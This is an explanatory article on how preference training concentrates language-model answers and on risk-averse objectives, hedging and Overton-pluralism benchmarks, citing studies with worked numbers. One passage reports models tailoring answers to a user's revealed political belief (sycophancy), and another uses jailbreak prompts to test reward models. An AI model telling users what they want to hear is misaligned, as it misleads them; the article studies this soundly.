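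The exponent $1 + \alpha/\beta$ combines a cause of concentration in the data with one in the objective, and either can operate alone. If a developer removed typicality bias from the data, the reward gap and the reference model would still concentrate the policy's answers as in the table above. If the developer kept the biased data and set β to 1, the policy would still become somewhat more concentrated, though far less than at β = 0.1. *Verbalized Sampling* uses this derivation to support the link from rater bias to mode collapse. Its main experiments change the prompt rather than compare models trained on biased and corrected preferences, so they can't establish how much of the observed collapse comes from raters.

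### How repetitive the models are

The largest measurement of repetition is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues. They collected 26,000 real queries that have no single correct answer and more than 31,000 human preference annotations, according to the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2026). The US public broadcaster KQED reports that, for the main comparison, they had each of 70 models answer 100 of the queries, 50 times per query.

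Individual models repeated themselves heavily, even with settings meant to increase variety. The blogger finisky reports in *The Hivemind of Language Models* that similarity exceeded 0.7 in 81% of response pairs and 0.8 in 61.2%. These figures are for a high sampling temperature combined with min-p decoding, which discards only words far less likely than the most likely next word. Different companies' models also resembled one another, with a similarity of 0.82 between DeepSeek-V3 and qwen-max. Reward models tracked human ratings less well on responses that divided annotators, even when overall quality was comparable.

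Maximising average reward can explain why each model keeps giving the same answer, but not why models from different companies give similar answers. For their answers to be similar, their reference models or reward models must favour the same responses. Overlapping training text, raters with similar tastes, and training on other models' outputs could each cause this, and the similarity scores don't distinguish between these causes.

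*Verbalized Sampling* measured repetition in creative writing, using models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and other families. For each of 100 prompts in each genre, the researchers collected 30 responses and defined diversity as 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs. They compared three ways of asking, and averaged the results across models:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
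|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 11.4% | 22.2% | 30.0% |
| Five responses at once | 18.3% | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Five responses with their probabilities | 21.9% | 34.7% | 62.5% |

The low score for poems partly reflects the task. Each model continued a given poem, and 30 people continuing the same poem would also produce related texts. The comparison between rows is more informative. The trained models could still produce the alternatives when asked differently. This fits the formula for the optimum, which applies to each prompt separately. When a user asks for five jokes, the highest-scoring response is a list, and a good list contains different jokes. The researchers estimate that their method, which also asks for probabilities, recovers about two thirds of the diversity a model had before post-training.

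Most of the gain in diversity for jokes came from asking for several at once. Human judges agreed, rating the diversity of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems, whose ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage from asking models to give probabilities with their answers. It tested Llama 8B and GPT-4o on simple questions with many valid answers and measured coverage, roughly the share of those answers that a model produced. With up to 100 answers per question, a plain request for all the answers reached 92.4% coverage with Llama and 92.8% with GPT-4o. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 89.3% with Llama and 77.6% with GPT-4o. An adapted version did slightly better than the plain request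 with Llama, at 93.8%, but worse with GPT-4o, at 87.2%.

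## Penalising disagreement with risk-averse objectives

Even when training leads a model to give one kind of answer, its developer can choose which kind. Maximising the mean score gives every user in the Schrödinger example the short answer A, which 40% of them score 2 out of 10. A risk-averse objective rates a response below its mean predicted score when the predicted scores are spread out. This lowers A relative to C, the medium answer that everyone scores 6. Investors reason the same way when they accept a lower expected return in exchange for a steadier one.

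### Five risk-averse scores

Let $R$ be the score that a randomly chosen user gives a response, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The two simplest objectives subtract a penalty from the mean:

$$\mu - \lambda\sigma^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mu - \lambda\sigma$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much average satisfaction the developer will give up for agreement. Two other objectives depend only on the least satisfied users. The lower quantile is the score at a chosen low percentile, such as the score that 10% of users fall at or below. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean score among a chosen bottom percentage of users.

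The entropic value uses everyone's score but gives low scores more influence:

$$V_\eta = -\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\eta R}\right]$$

The exponential turns each score into a number that grows quickly as the score falls. Averaging these numbers lets the low scores dominate, and the logarithm converts the result back to the original scale, so a response that everyone scores 6 has an entropic value of exactly 6. When $\eta$ is close to zero, the entropic value is close to the mean. When $\eta$ is very large, it approaches the lowest score that anyone gives. For small $\eta$ it is approximately $\mu - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\sigma^2$, so it behaves like a variance penalty with half the coefficient. (Many papers write $\beta$ for $\eta$, which has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.)

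The table applies each objective to the Schrödinger example.

| Objective | A | B | C | C beats A when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.20 | 5.40 | 6.00 | never |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 5.02 | 4.54 | 6.00 | λ is above 0.017 |
| Mean − 0.5 × standard deviation | 4.49 | 3.93 | 6.00 | λ is above 0.058 |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | the percentile is below the 40th |
| Mean of the worst half (CVaR) | 3.40 | 3.00 | 6.00 | the share is below 93% |
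| Entropic value, η = 0.1 | 5.60 | 4.99 | 6.00 | η is above 0.034 |

C overtakes A even with very mild risk aversion because A's mean is only 0.2 higher. The ranking of A and B depends more on the objective. B ranks above A at the 10th percentile because its unhappy users score it 3, while A's score it 2. The entropic value also ranks B above A once $\eta$ exceeds about 0.37, even though A has a higher mean and fewer unhappy users.

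A quantile can also change abruptly when the chosen percentile changes slightly. A's score is 2 at the 39th percentile and 9 at the 41st, so a developer who used the median would rate A at 9 and ignore the 40% of users who dislike it. CVaR changes gradually because it averages over the whole worst share.

Some of these objectives depend on the scale of the scores, which pairwise comparisons leave undetermined. A developer who doubled every score would have to halve $\eta$, or the $\lambda$ of the variance penalty, to keep the same ranking of responses. The standard deviation penalty, the quantile and CVaR give the same ranking on either scale without any change to their parameters.

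### The entropic value as a worst case

The entropic value has a second interpretation, which comes from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that hold up when some of the assumptions behind them are wrong. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use it to justify their method for choosing among responses. Suppose the raters may not represent the users, and write $P$ for the distribution of scores among the raters. Then

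$$V_\eta = \min_{Q}\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R] + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\right\}$$

Suppose an opponent wants the response to look bad and can replace $P$ with any other distribution $Q$ over the same scores. The entropic value is the lowest total the opponent can reach, where the total is the mean score under $Q$ plus a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between $Q$ and $P$. A larger $\eta$ reduces this penalty, so the opponent moves further from the raters' actual distribution.

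For A at $\eta = 0.1$, the opponent's best move is to change the mix of users from 60% short-answer and 40% detail to about 43% and 57%. A's mean then falls from 6.20 to 4.99. The penalty for changing the mix adds back 0.61, for a total of 5.60, which matches the table. C's mean is 6 under any mix, so the opponent cannot lower it. A developer who doubts that the raters were representative therefore has a practical reason to prefer C.

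The opponent chooses a different mix of users for each response. Against B, its best choice is to raise the share of users who want short answers to about 73%, whereas A is scored as if most users wanted detail. Each assumption is cautious for its own response, but they can't both be true, so the objective is not based on a forecast of any one population.

Zou and colleagues show that penalising the standard deviation similarly gives the lowest mean the opponent can reach under a limit on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The match is exact as long as the formula doesn't require a negative number of any kind of user. For A, it fails once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.22, because the formula then gives A less than 2, although no user scores it that low.

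### The price of agreement

In the original example, moving everyone from A to C lowers the average by only 0.2 points, because the 60% who want a short answer lose 3 points each and the 40% who want detail gain 4.

If everyone scored C at 5 instead of 6, choosing C over A would lower the short-answer users' scores by 4 points, raise the detail users' scores by 3, and lower the average by 1.2. C now overtakes A only when the variance penalty exceeds 0.102, six times the earlier threshold. The entropic value at $\eta = 0.1$ is still higher for A, at 5.60 against 5, and remains so until $\eta$ reaches about 0.2. A developer who sets $\lambda$ to 0.11 has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, to give up 1.2 points of average satisfaction to remove the disagreement over A.

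Variance penalties can also reject a change that helps some users and harms none. Suppose every user scores an explanation 5. After the developer adds an optional diagram, 40% of users score the explanation 9 and the other 60% still score it 5. The mean rises to 6.6, but the variance rises from 0 to 3.84, so the penalised score is $6.6 - 3.84\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 0.417, this is less than 5, and the objective ranks the version without the diagram higher. A penalty on the standard deviation produces the same error when $\lambda$ is above 0.82.

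The flaw arises because unusually high scores increase variance as much as unusually low ones. The other three objectives avoid it because raising some users' scores without lowering anyone's can never reduce a quantile, a CVaR or an entropic value. At $\eta = 0.1$, the version with the diagram has an entropic value of 6.41. The lower quantile doesn't penalise the improvement, but it may not reward it either, since the 10th percentile is 5 with or without the diagram.

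### Penalties for having too little data

Other methods penalise reward-model uncertainty, and their formulas can look almost identical. A common approach is to rank responses by a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true mean probably exceeds. For $K$ candidate responses with $n$ ratings each, Zou and colleagues derive a bound of the form

$$\hat\mu - c\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{n}}$$

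where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the observed ratings, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error and $c$ is a constant. (A further small term is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the ranking.) This also subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. But the multiple shrinks as $n$ grows, and with enough ratings the rule simply picks the response with the highest mean.

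In the earlier survey of Schrödinger users, suppose the developer subtracts one standard error from each mean and the survey averages happen to equal the true ones. With 100 raters, A scores 5.86 and loses to C, which scores 6. With 10,000 raters, A scores 6.17 and wins. A overtakes C at about 294 raters. If the developer penalises disagreement variance instead, C wins with either 100 or 10,000 raters.

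The two penalties address different concerns. Collecting more ratings would resolve a developer's worry that A's measured mean is a fluke, but not an objection to leaving 40% of users with an answer they find nearly useless. The spread within a predicted distribution may mix disagreement with the model's own errors, which is a problem for any method that uses that spread.

### A test on harmful responses

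Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether risk aversion makes a reward model less likely to favor harmful responses. They drew on earlier work on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a response its developer has tried to prevent. Many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness. For example, one prompt in the test asks for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, which would help the user but harm everyone else.

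The reward models were trained on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. An ordinary model could predict from the prompt which of the two criteria applied, because the harmlessness comparisons mostly involved prompts written to provoke bad behavior. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original human rater, its labels matched the rater's 63% of the time.

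They then collected pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with human raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The risk-averse versions used the 0.01 quantile of the predicted distribution instead of the mean. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations.

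| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
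| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking responses by the quantile instead of the mean cut the categorical model's preference for harmful responses by more than half and left its accuracy on helpfulness unchanged. Part of that improvement makes up for a weakness of the distributional models, which favoured the harmful response more often than the single-score model did when ranked by their means. The single-score model favoured the harmful response 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the categorical model using the quantile, which was 2 points less accurate on helpfulness. The model trained only on harmlessness was far better at avoiding harmful responses but no better than chance at recognising helpful ones.

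Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only reward models and trained no policy on the quantile. Training pushes a policy towards responses that score well, including ones whose predicted lower tail is wrong, and a test on fixed pairs of responses can't measure how often the policy would produce them.

The disagreement in this test is also between two labelling criteria, partly applied by GPT-3.5, rather than between groups of people. Refusals also score differently on the two criteria, because they are harmless but unhelpful. The quantile favoured the safe response to the stop-sign prompt because the model predicted a wider spread for the harmful one. The formula doesn't guarantee that the harmful response will have the wider spread, so the result depends on what the model learned from this dataset.

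### Choosing among finished responses

A developer can apply risk aversion without retraining any model. The policy writes several candidate responses, a reward model scores them, and the system shows the user the one with the best risk-averse score. Zou and colleagues use the entropic value as this score, with 16 candidates per prompt in their automated tests. The usual version, best-of-N, picks the candidate with the highest mean reward.

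They also tried two variants. One caps the risk premium, which is the mean minus the entropic value. In the Schrödinger example, the premium at $\eta = 0.1$ is 0.60 for A, 0.41 for B and 0 for C, so a cap of 0.5 would rule out A. To reduce disagreement further, the other variant chooses the candidate with the smallest standard deviation among those whose entropic value is within 0.25 of the best.

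All three rules need a distribution of scores for every candidate, but a deployed system can't ask several people to rate 16 drafts before it answers. Zou and colleagues therefore use the spread of reward model scores across rewordings of a candidate as a proxy for human disagreement. A language model rewords each candidate several times without changing its meaning, and the reward model scores every version. With eight rewordings, the scoring added about 2% to the total response time.

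This proxy measures how sensitive a reward model is to wording, not how much people disagree. Zou and colleagues compared it with the spread of human ratings for the same responses and found a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 means an identical ordering. The correlation fell to 0.41 after they adjusted for mean reward and response length. Of the 100 prompts with the highest proxy values, 64 were also among the 100 on which people disagreed most, compared with 20 expected by chance.

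The proxy failed on a riddle about which position a runner holds after overtaking the person in second place. Raters almost all agreed about the response, but the reward model's score moved sharply when the wording changed. The proxy also failed on a response that stopped just before stating the final answer to a probability problem. Raters disagreed widely about it, but the proxy was low because every rewording was cut off at the same place. Zou and colleagues say the proxy can screen for divisive prompts but doesn't accurately estimate how much raters disagree.

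The main human evaluation used prompts from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Five people rated each response from 0 to 10. The table gives the mean rating and, after the slash, the average standard deviation among raters.

| Selection rule | All prompts | Most divisive fifth of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean reward | 7.56 / 0.67 | 7.62 / 1.00 |
| Mean reward minus uncertainty of the reward model | 7.73 / 0.64 | 7.88 / 0.84 |
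| Mean reward minus a penalty for atypical responses | 7.82 / 0.61 | 7.81 / 0.85 |
| Highest entropic value | 7.84 / 0.60 | 8.18 / 0.74 |
| Near-best entropic value, smallest spread | 8.08 / 0.55 | 8.34 / 0.65 |

The second and third rules guard against errors in the reward model. One runs the reward model repeatedly with random parts switched off and penalises responses whose scores vary between runs. The other uses a separate model to detect responses unlike those in the training data. Across all prompts, the plain entropic rule performs almost the same as the penalty for atypical responses. Its advantage appears on the divisive prompts, as would be expected if it responds to disagreement.

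Surprisingly, the risk-averse rules also raised the mean rating, whereas switching from A to C in the Schrödinger example lowers it. With the same candidates, no rule can achieve a higher mean rating than one that always picks the candidate with the highest true mean. The gain therefore suggests that the penalty also corrected errors in the estimated means. The reward model's scores support this: with Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, the last rule in the table reduced mean reward slightly, from 4.53 to 4.46, although people liked its choices more. The experiment shows that the penalty helped, but not how much of the improvement came from accommodating people who disagree.

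The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The table implies that the last rule scores 0.52 points higher than the first on average, but a separate check in the same work, also based on people's absolute ratings, gives a gain of 0.13. For the fifth of prompts where the baseline response divided raters most, the gain is 1.04 in one analysis and 0.35 in another. Zou and colleagues also report a combined score, the mean minus 1.99 times the standard deviation. For the two entropic rules on divisive prompts, the published scores are about 0.3 higher than this formula gives, so it is safer to compare the means and standard deviations separately.

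Zou and colleagues also report a CVaR, which is the average of the mean ratings for the worst tenth of prompts. The last rule raised it from 6.73 to 7.62. A low CVaR means that some questions got poor answers, but it does not measure whether some users were consistently badly served.

A further test with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, compared the entropic rule with a CVaR rule, which picks the candidate whose worst tenth of scores is highest. Mean reward fell from 6.31 to 5.92 with the entropic rule and to 5.73 with the CVaR rule. The average spread fell from 3.14 to 2.73 and 3.01 respectively, so the CVaR rule lowered reward more but reduced the spread less. With only eight or nine scores per candidate, the worst tenth is a single score, which probably made the CVaR rule noisy. These figures come from a reward model, not from people.

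The same formula can also guard against a faulty reward model. Zou and colleagues scored each candidate with three reward models and combined the results with a second entropic average, taken over models instead of ratings, so a candidate needed a reasonable score from all three. This protects against one model's mistakes, but not against mistakes that all three share.

### Training a policy with a penalty

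To train a policy, a developer can replace the mean with the entropic value in the KL-regularised objective. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability and the KL strength is 0.1. With the mean as the score, the optimal policy gives A 88% of the time and C 12%. With the entropic value at $\eta = 0.1$, it gives C 98% of the time and A under 2%. The penalty changes the most likely answer from A to C and makes the policy slightly more concentrated.

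Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, trained policies with almost this objective, but they took the spread across criteria instead of people. Their main experiment used 20,000 medical prompts, each with its own rubric of up to 17 criteria. For each prompt the policy wrote 16 responses, and a language model judged whether each response met each criterion. The training code then standardised the results, so that $Z_j$ is how far a response is above or below the group's average on criterion $j$, in standard deviations. It combined the $M$ criteria with a soft minimum:

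$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-kZ_j}\right)$$

This is the entropic value with criteria in place of users and $k$ in place of $\eta$. A response that is one standard deviation above average on two criteria and two standard deviations below on a third has a plain average of 0, the same as a response that is average on all three. But its soft minimum at $k = 2$ is −1.45, so training pushes the policy away from it. Montero and colleagues want to prevent what they call constraint neglect, where a policy makes up for failing one requirement by doing very well on others.

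They compared the soft minimum with a plain average, with an explicit variance penalty ($\lambda = 1$), and with a single overall score from the judge. They tested all four on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical questions with its own scoring rubrics. Each cell gives the score at the best checkpoint and then at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

| Training signal | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
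|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of criteria | 0.178, then 0.111 | 0.192, then 0.022 | 0.207, then 0.042 |
| Single overall score | 0.167, then 0.072 | 0.196, then 0.160 | 0.242, then 0.143 |
| Average minus variance | 0.172, then 0.023 | 0.215, then 0.160 | 0.222, then 0.153 |
| Soft minimum | 0.180, then 0.154 | 0.214, then 0.152 | 0.254, then 0.217 |

At 14 billion parameters, the soft minimum reached 0.254 against 0.207 for the plain average. It also kept more of its gains, whereas the plain average lost most of its own by the end of training at the two larger sizes. However, at the best checkpoint the soft minimum had only a small lead over the best alternative, the single overall score, which reached 0.242. The standard deviations between runs were 0.017 and 0.011.

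The explicit variance penalty was unstable. It matched the soft minimum at 7 billion parameters but fell from 0.172 to 0.023 at 3 billion, well below the plain average. In a series of single runs at 7 billion, performance rose and fell irregularly as the researchers increased the penalty. They point out that a quadratic penalty grows without limit as the criteria diverge, while the soft minimum cannot fall below the lowest score.

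The soft minimum was also sensitive to its setting. In single runs at 7 billion parameters, raising $k$ gradually from 0.5 to 2 gave a final score of 0.204, and raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.000. Montero and colleagues chose the first schedule partly because of that result, and its average over five runs was 0.152. They chose it on the same benchmark they used for the final comparison, so the results may somewhat overstate the method's performance.

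A developer wants every response to satisfy rubric criteria such as accuracy, and averaging over criteria can hide a failure on one of them. Users, however, can want incompatible things, such as a short explanation and a detailed one. The HealthBench results show that a policy can learn from this kind of objective, but they provide no direct evidence about users who disagree in this way. If the developer replaced the criteria with groups of users, the soft minimum would become a gradual version of training for the worst-off group.

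Another family of training methods treats dissent as labelling error. Zou and colleagues compared two variants of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairwise choices without a separate reward model. Both variants assume that about 10% of the labels are wrong. People rated the resulting policies higher on average than the original model (7.80 and 8.17 against 7.56), but disagreed about their responses about as much as before (standard deviations of 0.65 and 0.69 against 0.67). Adding the entropic selection rule with the smallest spread reduced the standard deviations to 0.54 and 0.58.

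### Whom the penalty protects

Penalising disagreement can suppress answers that a minority values. If a response delights a few people and leaves most indifferent or annoyed, its scores are spread out and the penalty counts against it. But scores can also be spread out because a response pleases most people and fails a minority, and then the penalty protects that minority.

Both effects occur in the Schrödinger example. The detail users are the minority, and their favourite answer is B, but neither the mean nor any risk-averse objective in the table selects it. The choice is therefore between A, which they score 2, and C, which they score 6. The penalty helps them by favouring C, but it lowers the majority's score from 9 to 6.

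The diagram clearly supports the objection, because a strong variance penalty rejects it even though it pleases 40% of users and harms nobody. This is a reason to avoid penalties on the variance or standard deviation, but not to avoid the entropic value or CVaR. Those objectives penalise a minority's preferred answer only when someone else scores it low.

The protection is weak for small groups. If only 5% of users want detail, A's mean is 8.65 and its entropic value at $\eta = 0.1$ is 8.51, far ahead of C. The developer would have to raise $\eta$ to about 0.72, roughly 20 times the original threshold, for C to win. A 10th-percentile objective would ignore the group and score A at 9. The mean of the worst tenth would be 5.5, because half of that tenth are detail users, and C would win. A developer who wants to protect a group of known size should therefore prefer CVaR, averaging over a worst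 share of users not much larger than the group.

Zou and colleagues published some individual ratings that show which raters liked the risk-averse choice less than the baseline. One prompt asked whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, violates the rights of the American people. The baseline response argued forcefully that it does, and five raters gave it 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. The risk-averse choice described the agency's legal basis and got 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. Only the first rater, who had praised the baseline for stating the gun-rights case without hedging, gave it a lower score. On a question about transposing a product of matrices, the long baseline response got 3, 8, 6, 7 and 6, and the shorter risk-averse choice got 7, 7, 8, 8 and 7. Again, only the rater who had liked the baseline most scored the risk-averse choice lower.

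Those losses are small, and in both cases the new response also had a higher mean score, so maximising the raters' mean score would have selected it too. The examples don't test the harder case, in which the response raters disagree about less has a lower mean score.

The reply also assumes that people who are badly served give low scores. In the college admissions example of Siththaranjan and colleagues, a low-income student who has never heard of the Pell Grant may be satisfied with advice that leaves it out. Everyone would then score that advice as adequate, while advice that mentions the grant would get mixed scores because it bores the high-income majority. Every risk-averse objective would tend to favour the advice that omits the grant.

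Giving low scores extra weight also gives extra weight to people who score harshly or carelessly. If the detail users scored A at 0 instead of 2 to strengthen their case, A's mean would fall by 0.8 and its entropic value at $\eta = 0.1$ by 1.2. Montero and colleagues measured a similar effect with criteria by replacing the judgments on one criterion with random noise. A strict minimum then gave that criterion 2.1 times its equal share of influence. The soft minimum gave it 1.2 times its share, and the noise made no detectable difference to HealthBench scores. Milder risk aversion gives less extra weight to low scores, so it is less vulnerable to unreliable raters but also protects small groups less.

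## Hedging within one response

In the Schrödinger example, the medium answer C wins under every risk-averse objective. It is one kind of hedge, a single response that people who disagree can all accept. A model can also hedge by giving a short explanation followed by a full one, asking the user how much detail they want, or declining to take a side on a contested question. People score these hedges differently, so the choice of reward affects which kind a trained model produces.

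### Four kinds of hedge

The table adds two hedges to the example. The new scores are invented, like the old ones.

| Response | Users who want a short answer (60%) | Users who want detail (40%) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 11.76 |
| C, medium | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Two-sentence explanation, then a full one | 7 | 8 | 7.4 | 0.24 |
| Question about length, then the preferred answer | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 0 |
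| The same question, scored before the answer arrives | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0 |

Training favours a compromise like C when people's scores fall slowly as a response moves away from their favourite, so that everyone still finds the middle tolerable. This is only just true in the example, where C averages 6.0 and choosing between A and B by coin toss would average 5.8. If everyone scored C at 4, its mean would be lower than A's or B's, and only a penalty on disagreement could make training favour it.

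The two-part explanation is the closest to an Overton response, which sets out the range of reasonable answers. Each user gets their favourite answer plus some text they didn't want. If the unwanted text lowers scores by less than 2.8 points on average, this response has a higher mean score than A, so it wins even without a penalty for disagreement. The loss grows with the number of answers included. Two explanations fit in one reply, but a dozen would make it hard for each reader to find the one they want.

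A clarifying question scores 9 minus a penalty for making the user take an extra turn. It beats C if the penalty is below 3 points, and A if the penalty is below 2.8. These limits assume that everyone then gets the right answer. If one user in ten still gets the wrong one, the mean falls by 0.64, and asking beats C only if the penalty is below 2.36. Asking also makes sense only when users are divided. If 95% of them wanted a short answer, A's mean would be 8.65, and asking would beat it only if the penalty were below 0.35.

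Training will favour the question only if the reward also reflects the whole conversation. A rater who sees only the question will probably give it a low score, as in the last row, because it doesn't explain Schrödinger's cat.

Declining to take a side makes little sense when explaining physics, but it is common on political questions. Suppose half of users score a one-sided answer 9 and the other half score it 1, for a mean of 5 and a variance of 16. A reply stating only that the matter is personal gets 4 from everyone. Its mean is lower, but it scores higher overall if the developer subtracts more than 0.0625 times the variance from the mean. An Overton response, which sets out the main arguments, would score higher than both if everyone gave it 6, however large the penalty. Training should therefore favour the empty reply only if the policy rarely writes a good Overton response, or if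 the reward model underrates the ones it writes.

### How automated judges score hedges

Developers often use a language model instead of people to score responses, both to compare finished models and to supply rewards during training. Zhang and colleagues tested how such judges treat hedges, using prompts that leave out information needed for a good answer. The judge gave responses that answered several interpretations of the prompt an average of 8.48 out of 10, and responses that asked for clarification an average of 6.94. The two sets of responses may have differed in other ways, but a judge that scores a single turn gives a clarifying question no credit for the answer that would follow.

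They also examined WildBench, a benchmark that takes its prompts from real conversations and uses a language model as judge. They used their distributional reward model to select the 50 prompts whose responses it predicted would divide people most. Eight of these prompts were underspecified. In six of the eight, at least one model asked for clarification, and the clarifying response lost in five. Six cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but the result agrees with the scores above.

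On 21 of the 50 prompts, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. In a larger set of comparisons on which human annotators disagreed, the judge preferred a complying response to a refusal 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both responses were refusals, it favoured the one with more content. Refusals that suggested professional help won 77% of comparisons against those that didn't, and refusals that proposed some other solution won 74%. Even refusals that criticised the user's request won 65%, while those that plainly stated that the model couldn't comply won only 22%.

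A good judge would declare more ties when people disagree. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where annotators disagreed and in 73.1% of the pairs where they agreed on the better response.

Suppose a developer used the judge's scores as the reward, and the reference model was equally likely to ask a question or to answer both interpretations. With a gap of 1.54 points between 8.48 and 6.94, the formula for the KL-regularised optimum implies that the trained policy would answer both interpretations 82% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it would follow the judge's preference so closely that it would ask a question only about once in five million replies, even if most users would have been happier with the question.

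A judge may not favour a hedge on contested questions. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) compared how language models behave when they write answers, argue a side in a debate, and judge other models' arguments. The models wrote balanced answers but took definite positions as judges. For example, they tended to decide that cranberry juice doesn't help prevent urinary tract infections, although the scientific results are mixed. They also took sides on matters of taste, such as favouring watching sports on television because it is convenient. A policy trained on such judgments could lose the balance that the same model shows when it writes.

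### Measuring whether a response covers the range of views

A developer who wants Overton responses needs a way to measure them. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, proposed a simple one. For each question, they count the distinct viewpoints that people hold and calculate the fraction that a response represents:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{viewpoints represented in the response}}{\text{all viewpoints on the question}}$$

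A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over many questions, so a perfect model would score 1.

To find the viewpoints, the researchers recruited about 1,200 people who matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant answered, in their own words, three questions from a pool of 60 about politics, religion, work, family and similar subjects. Participants then voted on whether they agreed with each other's statements, and the researchers grouped people who voted alike. Participants also read answers from eight language models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each one represented their own perspective. A viewpoint counts as represented if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4.

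The method found six viewpoints on gun control. Suppose an answer represents the 61% of people who want stricter laws and the 5% who want some regulation but affirm the right to own guns. Its coverage is two out of six, or 0.33. A second version of the measure weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, so the answer's coverage would be 0.66.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on the plain measure, with an average of 0.39. Their average on the weighted version was 0.48, so the models tended to represent popular views better than rare ones. When the researchers counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it, coverage rose only to 0.69. The models all date from late 2024 or early 2025, so these scores don't describe current systems.

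People did not always feel represented by balanced answers. An earlier project, Model Slant, ranked models by how politically slanted people found their answers. OpenAI's o4-mini ranked as the second most slanted, yet it had the highest coverage of the eight models on the political questions, at 0.36. More generally, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between political neutrality and coverage. This doesn't prove that neutrality lowers coverage, but if an answer avoids taking sides by leaving out everybody's reasons, nobody will recognise their own view in it.

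Participants rated whether an answer represented them, which is different from whether they found it useful. Someone who wants help deciding how to vote might feel represented by a long list of positions and still be no closer to a decision.

What the user reveals can also narrow the range of views in an answer. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's written opinions into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer includes. Answers included fewer of them once the user had revealed a belief, which the study attributes to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model should adapt when a user mentions that they like detail, as in the Schrödinger example, but a user who mentions a political opinion hasn't asked to hear only arguments for it.

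Surveys are too slow to repeat for every new model, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict participants' ratings on the political questions. They gave the model each participant's written opinion and seven ratings of other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the mean of those seven ratings as the prediction gave an average error of 0.70, so most of the accuracy came from knowing how the participant rated other answers.

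The reported rank correlation between predicted and human scores for the models is 0.88. But each test replaced the human ratings of only one model and kept those of the other seven, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. When all eight models are ranked by their published predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. The largest error was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh on human scores and first on predicted scores. A developer could use the automated score for a rough first check, but a policy trained to maximise it might learn to raise the judge's score instead of representing more people.

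### Training a model to cover more views

Ordinary training already moves models some way towards Overton responses. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, re-examined why answers to open-ended questions become less varied after alignment training. They attribute much of the loss to models dropping irrelevant and unhelpful content and giving longer answers, each of which combines information that the original model would have spread over several. Some of the variety lost between answers may therefore reappear within each one.

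Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained for coverage directly. Their data describes everyday situations, each with at least five perspectives on it. Given a situation, the policy lists perspectives and then writes a summary for the user. Three things earn reward:

- **Coverage**, worth up to 1.5 points, is the fraction of the reference perspectives that the policy's list matches.
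- **Uniqueness**, worth up to 0.3 points, is the fraction of the listed perspectives that are distinct from one another.
- **Format**, worth up to 0.2 points, depends on whether the response follows the required layout.

A small model matches listed perspectives to reference perspectives by similarity of meaning. The matching is one-to-one, so five paraphrases of the same idea can't all count. Without this rule, the average score on situations with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 39.4. The score is a separate language model's average estimate, from 0 to 100, of the probability that the response implies a reference perspective.

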